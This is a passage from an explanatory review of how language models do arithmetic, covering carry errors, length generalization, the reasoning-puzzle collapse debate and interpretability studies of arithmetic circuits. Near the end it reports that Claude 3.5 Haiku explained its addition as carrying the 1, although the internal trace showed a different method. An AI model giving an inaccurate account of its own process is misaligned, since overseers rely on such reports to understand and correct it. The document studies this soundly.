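The slip rate doubles in the second sum because the units column also totals 9, so a slip can occur in either of two columns. An error in that sum is still about ten times as probable under the noisy estimate as under slips. An error in the third sum is strong evidence against the lookahead heuristic. Larger models add three-digit numbers reliably, so testing them would require putting the same digits inside longer numbers.

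Published results only partly settle this. Qwen3-4B's errors were concentrated near whole-number values of Φ, which favours the noisy estimate, because slips at a constant rate would make the error rate nearly flat between 0.9 and 1.0.

The evidence is mixed for Mistral and Gemma. If their noise were also 0.05, their average accuracy would be about 68% on sums like 246 + 155 and 76% on sums like 256 + 142. Both figures are closer than 50% to what Baeumel and colleagues observed. But the same noise should also cause about five first-digit errors in 200 sums where the next column does determine the carry, because Φ can still be near 1. Mistral made none and Gemma made two. The noise level comes from another model and a harder task, so a small discrepancy means little.

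Sums built to test carrying can also be easy for reasons unrelated to carrying. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that three versions of a model were 96.8% to 100% accurate when a carry ran through every column, but 65.6% to 73.8% accurate on sums whose digits merely suggested a long chain of carries. A model that had learned to expect a carry whenever the digits suggested one could produce this result, so a test of carrying needs both kinds of sum.

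A model can score perfectly on random sums without adding exactly if it looks several columns ahead for carries but no further. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the weights of two small models. All ten resulting versions scored 100% on 3,000 random sums of up to 30 digits. Yet the agent reported that all ten can fail when 5 to 8 consecutive columns each have digits that add up to 9. The chance of five such columns in a row is about 1 in 100,000 at any given place, so most test sets of that size would contain no examples.

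### Newer models and tools

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail at the lengths Bie and colleagues tested, at least when they can reason in text before answering. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, compared ten models on 31 October 2026, using 20 problems at each length and allowing each model up to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer. The table shows three leading models and one smaller open model.

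| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits (60) | 300-digit sums (20) | 1,000-digit sums (20) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 |

The comparison with the earlier results isn't exact, because the earlier prompt asked for only the answer, but it does show that the errors of early 2026 did not reflect a lasting limit of language models.

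Many of the remaining failures were replies that ran out of tokens rather than wrong sums. These made up nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors and most errors of the other open models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer well within the limit, and their seven wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. A single missed carry could explain a one-digit error, and a shifted number could explain an error of hundreds of digits, but Mohsenvand did not classify the errors.

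When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script, which can do the arithmetic exactly. Bie and colleagues found that its few remaining errors came from not running code or from copying the result incorrectly.

Mohsenvand also built a system in which a small model does exact arithmetic without a calculator. The model sees three cells of a worksheet at a time and writes the result of one step, while ordinary software moves it around the sheet. Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 views the model can encounter, so its accuracy on longer numbers does not have to be estimated from a sample. The system got all 220 problems right. A version that also held conversations and decided when to use the worksheet still set up about 7% of word problems incorrectly.

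### Multiplication errors that keep the right parity

Multiplication involves many additions, so a model that adds with a noisy carry might also multiply with one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested this on five small open models with 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The models completed expressions such as "47 × 36 =" directly.

For products of two-digit numbers, the noisy quantization formula did not fit the errors of Qwen3.5-2B. The formula's R² was −1.74, which means it predicted the error rates worse than their average would. One reason may be that carries are much larger in multiplication. In a sum of three numbers the carry is never more than 2, but in 99 × 99 the tens column passes on a carry of 17. The model also has to compute several partial products before adding them, so noise could enter at more than one stage.

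The wrong digits are stronger evidence against the formula. Of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). For example, 47 × 36 is 1692, so the wrong answer 1672 keeps the parity of the tens digit, while 1682 does not. Random wrong digits would match the correct digit's parity about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. A carry that is wrong by 1 always changes the parity of the digit it affects, so the noisy carry errors seen in addition would have pushed the 92.7% figure towards zero.

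At the other end of the answer, however, 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by 1, although only the largest products have digits in these columns. One model can therefore produce different patterns of error in different columns of the same kind of problem.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. They did not examine the model's internal activity, but their suggestion fits earlier evidence that networks encode numbers partly as repeating patterns. A shortcut could also explain some of the effect. The product of two even numbers is a multiple of 4, and in a multiple of 4 the tens digit is odd if the units digit is 2 or 6 and even otherwise. A model that had learned this rule would often get the tens digit's parity right without working out the tens column.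 Repeating the analysis for products of two odd numbers, where the rule does not apply, would show how much the shortcut contributes.

The effect was weaker or absent in the other models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
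| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma preserved parity only at chance level. Llama reads up to three digits as one token, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may have been too inaccurate to show it. That is possible, but low accuracy alone doesn't remove the pattern, since Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right and still preserved parity in 91% of its wrong hundreds digits. The pattern seems to depend on the model and not just on the task.

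Similar errors occur in counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a count exactly 100 too low on lists too long for it to count reliably. When it answered in digits, 32 of its 47 errors were of this kind. It made the same mistake when it answered in words, giving "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. The other six models made no errors of a round hundred, but they were tested on at most 300 items and might make such errors on longer lists.

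## When longer problems defeat a system: missing algorithm or limited resources?

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds exactly, but it reports an error when a sum needs nine digits. People don't conclude from this error that the calculator can't add, but when a neural network solves short problems and fails on longer ones, researchers often conclude that it never learned the general procedure. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than any seen in training, "a sharp probe" of whether a network has learned an algorithm or a shortcut.

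An exact procedure for addition works at every length, so failure at 30 digits rules one out only if nothing else limits the system. The calculator's display is one such limit, and a network's tendency to lose track of which digit is which in a long number would be another. The same paper notes that length generalization depends heavily on the position code, the signal that marks each token's place in the text.

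### Networks trained only on short problems

Researchers study this by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch, so that they know every problem length used in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained such networks to count from one number to another. A network trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly up to length 100. On addition, the networks did no better than chance once a problem was five or more tokens longer than those in training.

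Zhou and colleagues proposed that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L contains only operations that a transformer can easily learn. It excludes arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input, and it excludes loops because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The training examples must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

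Copying shows the effect of position most clearly. Networks trained on sequences of up to 40 different symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly, but they failed when the sequence used only two distinct symbols, such as a b a a b. If every symbol is different, the network can find its place by looking for the one it just wrote. If symbols repeat, it has to track its position in the sequence. Copying involves no calculation, so a missing calculation can't explain the failure.

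Addition has the same difficulty, because the network has to find the matching digits of two numbers. Zhou and colleagues labelled each digit with a letter, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The labels removed this difficulty, and networks could add random numbers longer than those in training. But carrying was a separate difficulty, and networks that wrote the answer from left to right still failed on sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619. Writing the units digit first solved this problem for most networks trained on more than 40 digits, and so did training on carry chains of every length.

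### Changing how the network marks position

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built the labels into the network. An ordinary position code counts tokens from the start of the text, so the units digits of two numbers get unrelated codes. Their "Abacus" code restarts with each number. Because the numbers were written units first, both units digits got code 1 and both tens digits got code 2. During training, the count began at a random value between 1 and 100, so the network was trained on the codes it would need for longer numbers.

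After a day of training on numbers of up to 20 digits, networks reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. On sums longer than those in training, networks with the new position code and a standard design averaged 92.9% accuracy, and a design that reuses its layers raised this to 99.1%. These networks could handle sums six times the training length, compared with about 2.5 times for earlier methods. McLeish and colleagues concluded that transformers have more trouble lining up the digits than adding them.

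If changing the position code fixes the failure, the original failure was little or no evidence about whether the network could carry, because a network that can't match the digits will fail on long sums either way. The fix doesn't prove that the original network could carry, however, because McLeish and colleagues trained new networks with the new code, and these may have learned a procedure that the old ones never did.

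Later experiments have separated position from calculation more completely. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained networks to output the symbol that stood three positions earlier, using sequences of up to 16 symbols. At length 48, a network that encoded the distance between tokens was still perfect, while one that had learned a separate code for each position fell to 37%. The second network remained accurate at the 16 positions it had trained on, a third of the total, and dropped to chance after them. Errors that begin at a particular position in the text, however easy the problem is there, indicate a failure of the position code.

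*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examined the task of retrieving the item at a given position. A transformer can in theory do this at any length, but trained networks averaged only 60% at ten times the training length. Rescaling the position signal raised this to 85%.

How long an input a network can handle on one task can also depend on what other tasks it has learned. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained on a task alone failed on longer inputs. When a network trained on short examples of one task also learned a related task with longer examples, it could handle longer inputs on the first task too.

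### Failures that a position code does not cure

Position was only part of the problem for the small networks in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. After training on two-digit addition, a network got 92% of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007. Position codes modelled on earlier fixes, including the Abacus code, left accuracy on these padded sums at or near zero. Including the new layout in training raised it to 44%, but that network still got no true three-digit sums right when nothing carried into the hundreds.

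The remaining failure did involve carrying. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is only ever a carry, 0 or 1. The networks seem to have kept treating it as a carry in longer sums, so for 241 + 320 they would favour 0 over 5 in the hundreds place. Training on examples aimed at this mistake reversed the preference, while the same amount of repeated training data did not. Accuracy on three-digit sums still rose to at most 4.5%. Further training on how to combine the upper and lower digits raised it to between 54% and 70%, depending on the type of sum. The low score on longer sums therefore had several causes, and fixing one revealed the next.

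A longer problem can have a larger input or require more steps. Gokul and Meher (2026) separated the two in *ORION*, using a paper-folding task. They trained networks on up to four folds of sheets four or six cells wide, and accuracy on such problems was 97%. Accuracy fell to 2.1% with five to eight folds, but a position code based on distance raised it to 65.1%. On sheets eight cells wide with a familiar number of folds, the same change raised accuracy only from 17.1% to 19.1%. The paper's results table shows that the gain came on problems with more steps, although in the abstract Gokul and Meher credit the code with handling longer inputs.

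### Success on longer problems can also mislead

A network that passes a test on inputs many times longer than its training examples may still lack an exact procedure. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, describe the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that handled random binary arithmetic at 100 times its training length. In later tests, it failed on long carries and on highly regular numbers, which random tests rarely include.

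Theory gives a more general reason for caution. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues turned the proposal of Zhou and colleagues into a theorem in 2025, using C-RASP, a related language based on counting, and assuming an idealised learner. Yang and colleagues then asked how long the training examples have to be. Their hypothetical learner is trained on every example up to some length, fits them all perfectly, and is given the maximum size of the program it is looking for.

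No algorithm can calculate, in general, the input length up to which a program must be correct to guarantee that it is correct on all longer inputs. This has been proved even for programs with only two levels of nested counting. The length needed grows faster than any computable function of the program's size, so two fairly short programs can agree on every input up to an enormous length and then disagree. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is closer to how real computers run them, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program. Typical tasks may be easier, but these results show that a long run of correct answers cannot by itself guarantee that the answer to a longer problem will be right.

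Papazov and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the learned procedure itself. They trained small networks on records of an expert program moving around a grid. The records showed what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state. The network reads one cell at a time, and the grid grows as needed, so the network doesn't have to hold the whole problem in memory. After training on 250 records of decimal sums with at most three digits, it passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest they tried. They then extracted a simple rule table from the network and proved that the table follows the school addition algorithm at every length. The proof for the network itself depends on further assumptions, which they checked experimentally.

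*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) found a similar benefit from external tools. A network trained on multiplication problems whose first number had up to 20 digits was accurate at every size tested, up to 1,000 digits. Transformers trained on the same examples generally did worse on longer problems, so a workspace outside the network helps but is not always enough.

### A length curve that separates two mechanisms

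Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a case where performance on longer problems does help identify the procedure. They trained language models to follow three or five objects through sequences of 100 shuffles and give the new order after each shuffle.

Each model learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative mechanism, the network repeatedly merges neighbouring shuffles into one. Each round doubles the number of shuffles covered, so 100 shuffles take seven rounds. The other mechanism first counts the odd shuffles, which are those equivalent to an odd number of swaps between two objects. The final order is odd if this count is odd and even otherwise, which rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. The network then works out which of the remaining orders is correct by merging shuffles.

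Both types of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, then dropped steeply, so accuracy on the final order alone would be weak evidence about the mechanism. Li and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers still had the correct parity (odd or even). In the associative models, accuracy on both measures fell below 98% at the same length. In the models that used the shortcut, parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the complete answer did.

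The comparison works because each mechanism would produce a different relation between the two curves. Resource limits are an unlikely explanation for the difference, since models with the same design and training examples could end up with different mechanisms when only the order of the examples changed. Measurements inside the networks sorted the models into the same two groups.

The associative mechanism is a general procedure, yet the models that showed signs of it still failed not far beyond the training length. If these models use it, they are a counterexample to the claim that failure on long problems shows the algorithm is missing. But Li and colleagues say that the signs they looked for, though necessary for each mechanism, don't prove that a model uses it.

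### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

The best-known dispute about longer problems concerns reasoning models, language models trained to write out their working before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

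| Puzzle | Task | Size at which models collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs between pegs, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | About 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor among rival agents | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
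| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues used "collapse" to mean that accuracy fell to nearly zero and stayed there. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, usually while well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving them an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not much change the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed. The researchers concluded that the models are limited in exact computation and do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

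Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. The Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list for fifteen discs would take over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that the models had received zero on River Crossing problems that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

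Neither objection explains the collapse, although both were right about the largest puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues removed from a revised version. A ten-disc solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and twelve discs still fit within the limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before this point and suggests that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But an answer cut short would contain correct moves and then end, whereas Shojaee and colleagues typically found a wrong move after about 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten discs. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a solution.

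### How small slips can look like a collapse

Occasional slips explain the Tower of Hanoi results better than output limits do. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles. If every move carried the same independent risk of a slip, and the model otherwise followed the shortest solution, that risk would be about 0.67% per move. The formula for independent slips then gives these success rates:

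| Discs | Moves | Expected success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant slip rate can make accuracy collapse suddenly as discs are added. Half of all long attempts would also contain an error within the first 104 moves, close to where errors in ten-disc puzzles typically began. Shojaee and colleagues rightly used these early errors to argue that output limits did not explain the failures, but a constant slip rate would also produce early errors.

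They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its word choice switched off, and it still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. This doesn't rule out slips, because a model without that randomness would repeat the same slips on every run.

A constant slip rate doesn't explain all of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve discs but after move 100 with ten, whereas a constant rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. In River Crossing, the first error often came around move 4 of 11, which would require a far higher slip rate than in Tower of Hanoi. River Crossing also requires the solver to search for a safe sequence, so failure there is better evidence that the models lacked a method, although Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

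The test in which the models received an algorithm is hard to interpret. Seeing the standard solution to Tower of Hanoi again would not help a model that had already learned it. Shojaee and colleagues added Checker Jumping to answer this objection, but the algorithm they supplied for it was a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes those that reach a dead end, so the models still had to find the solution by trial and error.

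Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the fifteen-disc puzzle, and they were highly accurate in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the procedure, perhaps from memory, but not that they could carry out thousands of steps. Shojaee and colleagues were interested in the ability to carry out the steps. From around eight discs, a model with a 0.67% slip rate would usually fail to do so, even if it could state the procedure.

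The collapse points come from models of early 2025, and newer models seem to slip far less often. GPT-6.1 Sol made one error in Mohsenvand's 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers, which implies a slip rate of roughly 0.005% per column, over 100 times lower than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Addition is a different task from the ten-disc puzzle, but a 1,000-digit sum has about as many columns as the puzzle has moves.

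### When an appeal to limits can be tested

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who cite Firestone, show in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* how to check whether a performance limit explains a failure.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and they held that neural networks do not explain why. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network trained on many small artificial languages had met this challenge. In these languages, some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions, such as "repeat the previous disc three times".

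Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network with other numbers of repeats. It could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, though less reliably towards the upper end, but not nine times. Limited memory could explain the failure at nine, but not the network's failure when the instruction was to repeat the disc once, which requires less memory than any of the tasks it could do. In training, the instructions had always produced between two and eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions that produced four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times either, a gap in the middle of the range that memory limits do not predict.

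Goodale and Mascarenhas's results make the memory explanation very unlikely for this network. If memory were the problem, the network would have succeeded on short outputs, but it failed on them. The results do not show that every neural network has this weakness. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give people these new tests, although they strongly suspect people would pass.

An experimenter who can't remove a supposed limit can still test it by predicting which problems the system should solve despite it. For Tower of Hanoi, an experimenter could show a model a ten-disc puzzle at a random point in the standard solution and ask for only the next 30 moves. If the model fails long puzzles only because it slips on 0.67% of moves, it should succeed on this task about 82% of the time, whether it starts at move 1 or move 900. If it succeeds near the beginning and fails from the middle, slips alone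 can't be the reason, and it becomes more likely that the model was reproducing a familiar opening.

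## Inside the network: do arithmetic circuits match the diagnosis?

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a neural network and change any part of it, which they can't do with a fielder or a pupil. This lets them check whether the network contains the procedure that its errors suggest. Work on arithmetic has concentrated on numbers short enough to fit in one token, so that the model produces its whole answer in a single step. This simplifies the analysis but leaves out long sums, where the typical errors involve misaligned numbers or carries from one token to the next.

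### How patching and ablation work

A transformer represents each token of a problem as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using thousands of units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the strength of its response. After the last layer, the network scores every possible next token, and the highest-scoring token is its most probable answer.

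Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) for the circuit behind basic arithmetic, meaning the subset of components that accounts for the models' behaviour on it. Their main tool was activation patching. For the problem 226 − 68, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and save the activations.
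2. Run the model on 226 − 68, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much the probability of 158, the right answer, falls and how much the probability of 38, the answer to the other problem, rises.
4. Repeat this for every component and average over many pairs of problems.

With P for a probability before the patch and P* for the same probability after it, the effect of a component is

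E = ½ · [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

A patch that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 has an effect of ½ · (1 + 1) = 1. Patching a component that plays no part in the calculation has an effect close to 0.

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. The researcher sets the activation to zero or to its average over many problems. Using the average keeps the component's usual level of activity but removes anything specific to the problem. Ablating a circuit tests whether the model needs it, while ablating everything else tests whether the circuit is enough on its own.

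In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything outside this circuit, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness is the right answer's score divided by the highest score, rescaled so that the whole model gets 1 and a fully ablated model gets 0.

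On any one problem, a faithfulness below 1 means that a wrong answer has the highest score. An average of 0.96 is high, but it isn't the same as 96% accuracy, because it could come from a few bad failures or from many near misses.

### A bag of partial rules

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high in the layers that produced the answer. Many responded to recognisable patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a particular remainder, a digit in a particular place or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

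They sorted the neurons automatically by comparing the problems that activated each neuron most strongly with the problems to which a given rule applied. If at least 60% of the problems matched, they assigned the neuron to that rule. They were able to assign 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to a rule this way.

The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Few problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron is very unlikely to match that rule by chance. But the first number is even in half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would match the rule "the first number is even" about 50% of the time.

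Ablation gives better evidence that the labels reflect what the neurons do. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons assigned to one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. They then removed, for each problem, neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons assigned to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

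These experiments measured only whether the answer was still right. A more demanding test would be to predict how the answer will be wrong. For example, removing the neurons that respond to the last digit should produce answers of about the right size that end in the wrong digit.

The circuit was less helpful in explaining the models' own mistakes. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, and Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it had solved with 50 it had not. The unsolved problems had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the bag simply had too few rules for them. But together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less than the matching neurons did for solved problems.

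Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly. This is close to restating that the answer was wrong, since a model errs whenever another number scores higher. To explain why a model answered 148 instead of 158, a researcher would also need to know which neurons raised the score of 148.

The circuit also describes only part of what the weaker models do, because Nikankin and colleagues located it using problems the models had solved. GPT-J solved just 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions. Most of their experiments used numbers from 0 to 300, and none tested unusual lengths, so they did not observe how the bag of heuristics fails on longer numbers, where a general algorithm should still work.

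### When partial rules give an exact answer

Several partial rules can together determine an answer completely. Each rule in the table eliminates some possible answers to 226 − 68. The first is the rule followed by the neuron described above. The others are illustrations, but they belong to types that Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Rule for the result | Numbers that still fit |
| --- | --- |
| It lies between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
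| It ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| It leaves 2 when divided by 4 | 158, 178 |
| It leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

The rule about division by 4 is unnecessary here, because the other three already leave only 158. Without the rule about the last digit, 158 and 170 would remain. Such overlap helps explain why the models still solved many problems after losing all the neurons for one rule.

Some sets of rules work for every problem in a range. The remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 and no two numbers in that range share all three remainders. In the problem 226 − 68, 226 leaves remainders of 2, 6 and 5, and 68 leaves 5, 2 and 3. Subtracting them gives −3, 4 and 2, and −3 is equivalent to 4 on division by 7. The answer is 158, the only number in the range with remainders of 4, 4 and 2.

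There is no evidence that Llama3-8B subtracts in exactly this way, although Nikankin and colleagues included remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 among the rules they looked for. Such a method would be exact for every answer that Llama3-8B can write as a single token, even though each remainder is only a partial rule. It would fail for larger answers. For example, 900 + 259 is 1,159, which leaves the same three remainders as 158, so the method would give an answer 1,001 too small.

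"Heuristic" can therefore mean two things. A neuron is heuristic if it responds to only part of the relevant information, while a whole model is heuristic if its procedure has no guarantee beyond some range or gives wrong answers within it. Finding heuristic neurons doesn't establish that the whole model is heuristic. Llama3-8B's errors on small numbers show that its bag of rules is not perfectly reliable, but an exact procedure with occasional slips would also make errors. The rules in the network also raise or lower candidates' scores instead of eliminating candidates as they do in the table, so several weak contributions to a wrong number can make it score higher than the right one.

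A transformer can also contain a more conventional exact procedure. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a network trained on addition, in which the researchers verified the complete addition algorithm. They then inserted this network into a larger untrained one and trained the larger network to add and subtract. It reused the addition circuits for both operations. The transformer design therefore does not make the bag of heuristics inevitable.

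### Numbers as clock hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the newer Llama3.1-8B. They described what they found as an algorithm. On sums of numbers from 0 to 99, the models' internal code for a number *a* was approximately a combination of *a* itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

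Each pair works like a clock whose hand goes round once every *T* numbers. To add two numbers, the network would turn the hand by the first number's angle and then by the second's. On the clock with *T* = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the clock with *T* = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

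To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in a reconstruction built from only these nine terms. The reconstruction raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine dimensions. The clocks also appear to be necessary. When they fitted a very accurate straight line to GPT-J's number codes and added numbers using only their positions on that line, this method solved fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J solved over 80%. Small errors in size matter here, as they do in the noisy carry model of Wen and colleagues.

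The evidence is weakest for the addition step. Kantamneni and Tegmark located the layers where the code for the sum appears, but they could not isolate the operation that combines the two numbers' clocks into one. They suggest the network uses trigonometric identities. In Llama3.1-8B, the code for the sum accounted for less of the behaviour, and they suspect this model also uses other methods.

The clocks and the bag of heuristics may describe the same activity, either as parts of one method or as a set of separate rules. A neuron that responds to even results could be reading the clock with *T* = 2, and one that responds to results ending in 8 could be reading the clock with *T* = 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, with slowly repeating features for the approximate size of the answer and quickly repeating ones for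 properties such as whether it is odd or even.

### Answers that are wrong by ten

GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that GPT-J adds column by column and often fails to carry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries explain the answers that were 10 too low. A carry can be missed only when the units digits add up to 10 or more, so if missed carries were the cause, such sums should be especially common among these answers. They were not significantly more common there than among the other errors. The test covered more than 400 of these answers, and two random units digits add up to 10 or more only 45% of the time, so the test would almost certainly have shown a difference if missed carries had caused most of them.

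The clocks offer a better explanation. Changing an answer by 10 doesn't move the hands of the clocks with *T* = 2, 5 and 10, and it moves the hand of the 100 clock by only a tenth of a turn. A number that is wrong by 10 therefore gets nearly as much support as the right answer. GPT-J's scores did most often repeat with a period of 10. They also tended to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why more answers were too low than too high.

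A researcher without access to the network could have run the units-digit test, because it needed only the problems and the answers. The internal analysis provided a specific explanation for the errors other than a missed carry.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a closely related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, with units called features that were easier to interpret than neurons, and followed how these features influenced one another. When the model answered 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. A second path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

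Neither path carries a 1 into the tens column. The last digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 as nearby candidates, and 95 is the closest to 92. Combining the paths this way gives the exact sum as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from it. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by 10, as many of GPT-J's were.

The Anthropic researchers then changed the features to test whether the paths did what the trace suggested. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers disrupted the size estimate but left the last-digit path alone. The same 6 + 9 feature was also active when the model completed a journal citation, where it had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and adding 36 to it gives the right answer, 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for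 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence than a general fall in accuracy, because they could predict the wrong digit from the fact that 9 + 9 ends in 8. However, the stand-in only approximates the real network, so the trace may have missed other paths.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace contained no such steps. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. When a model answers without written working, its account of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it calculated the answer.

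### Comparing lengths without converting them

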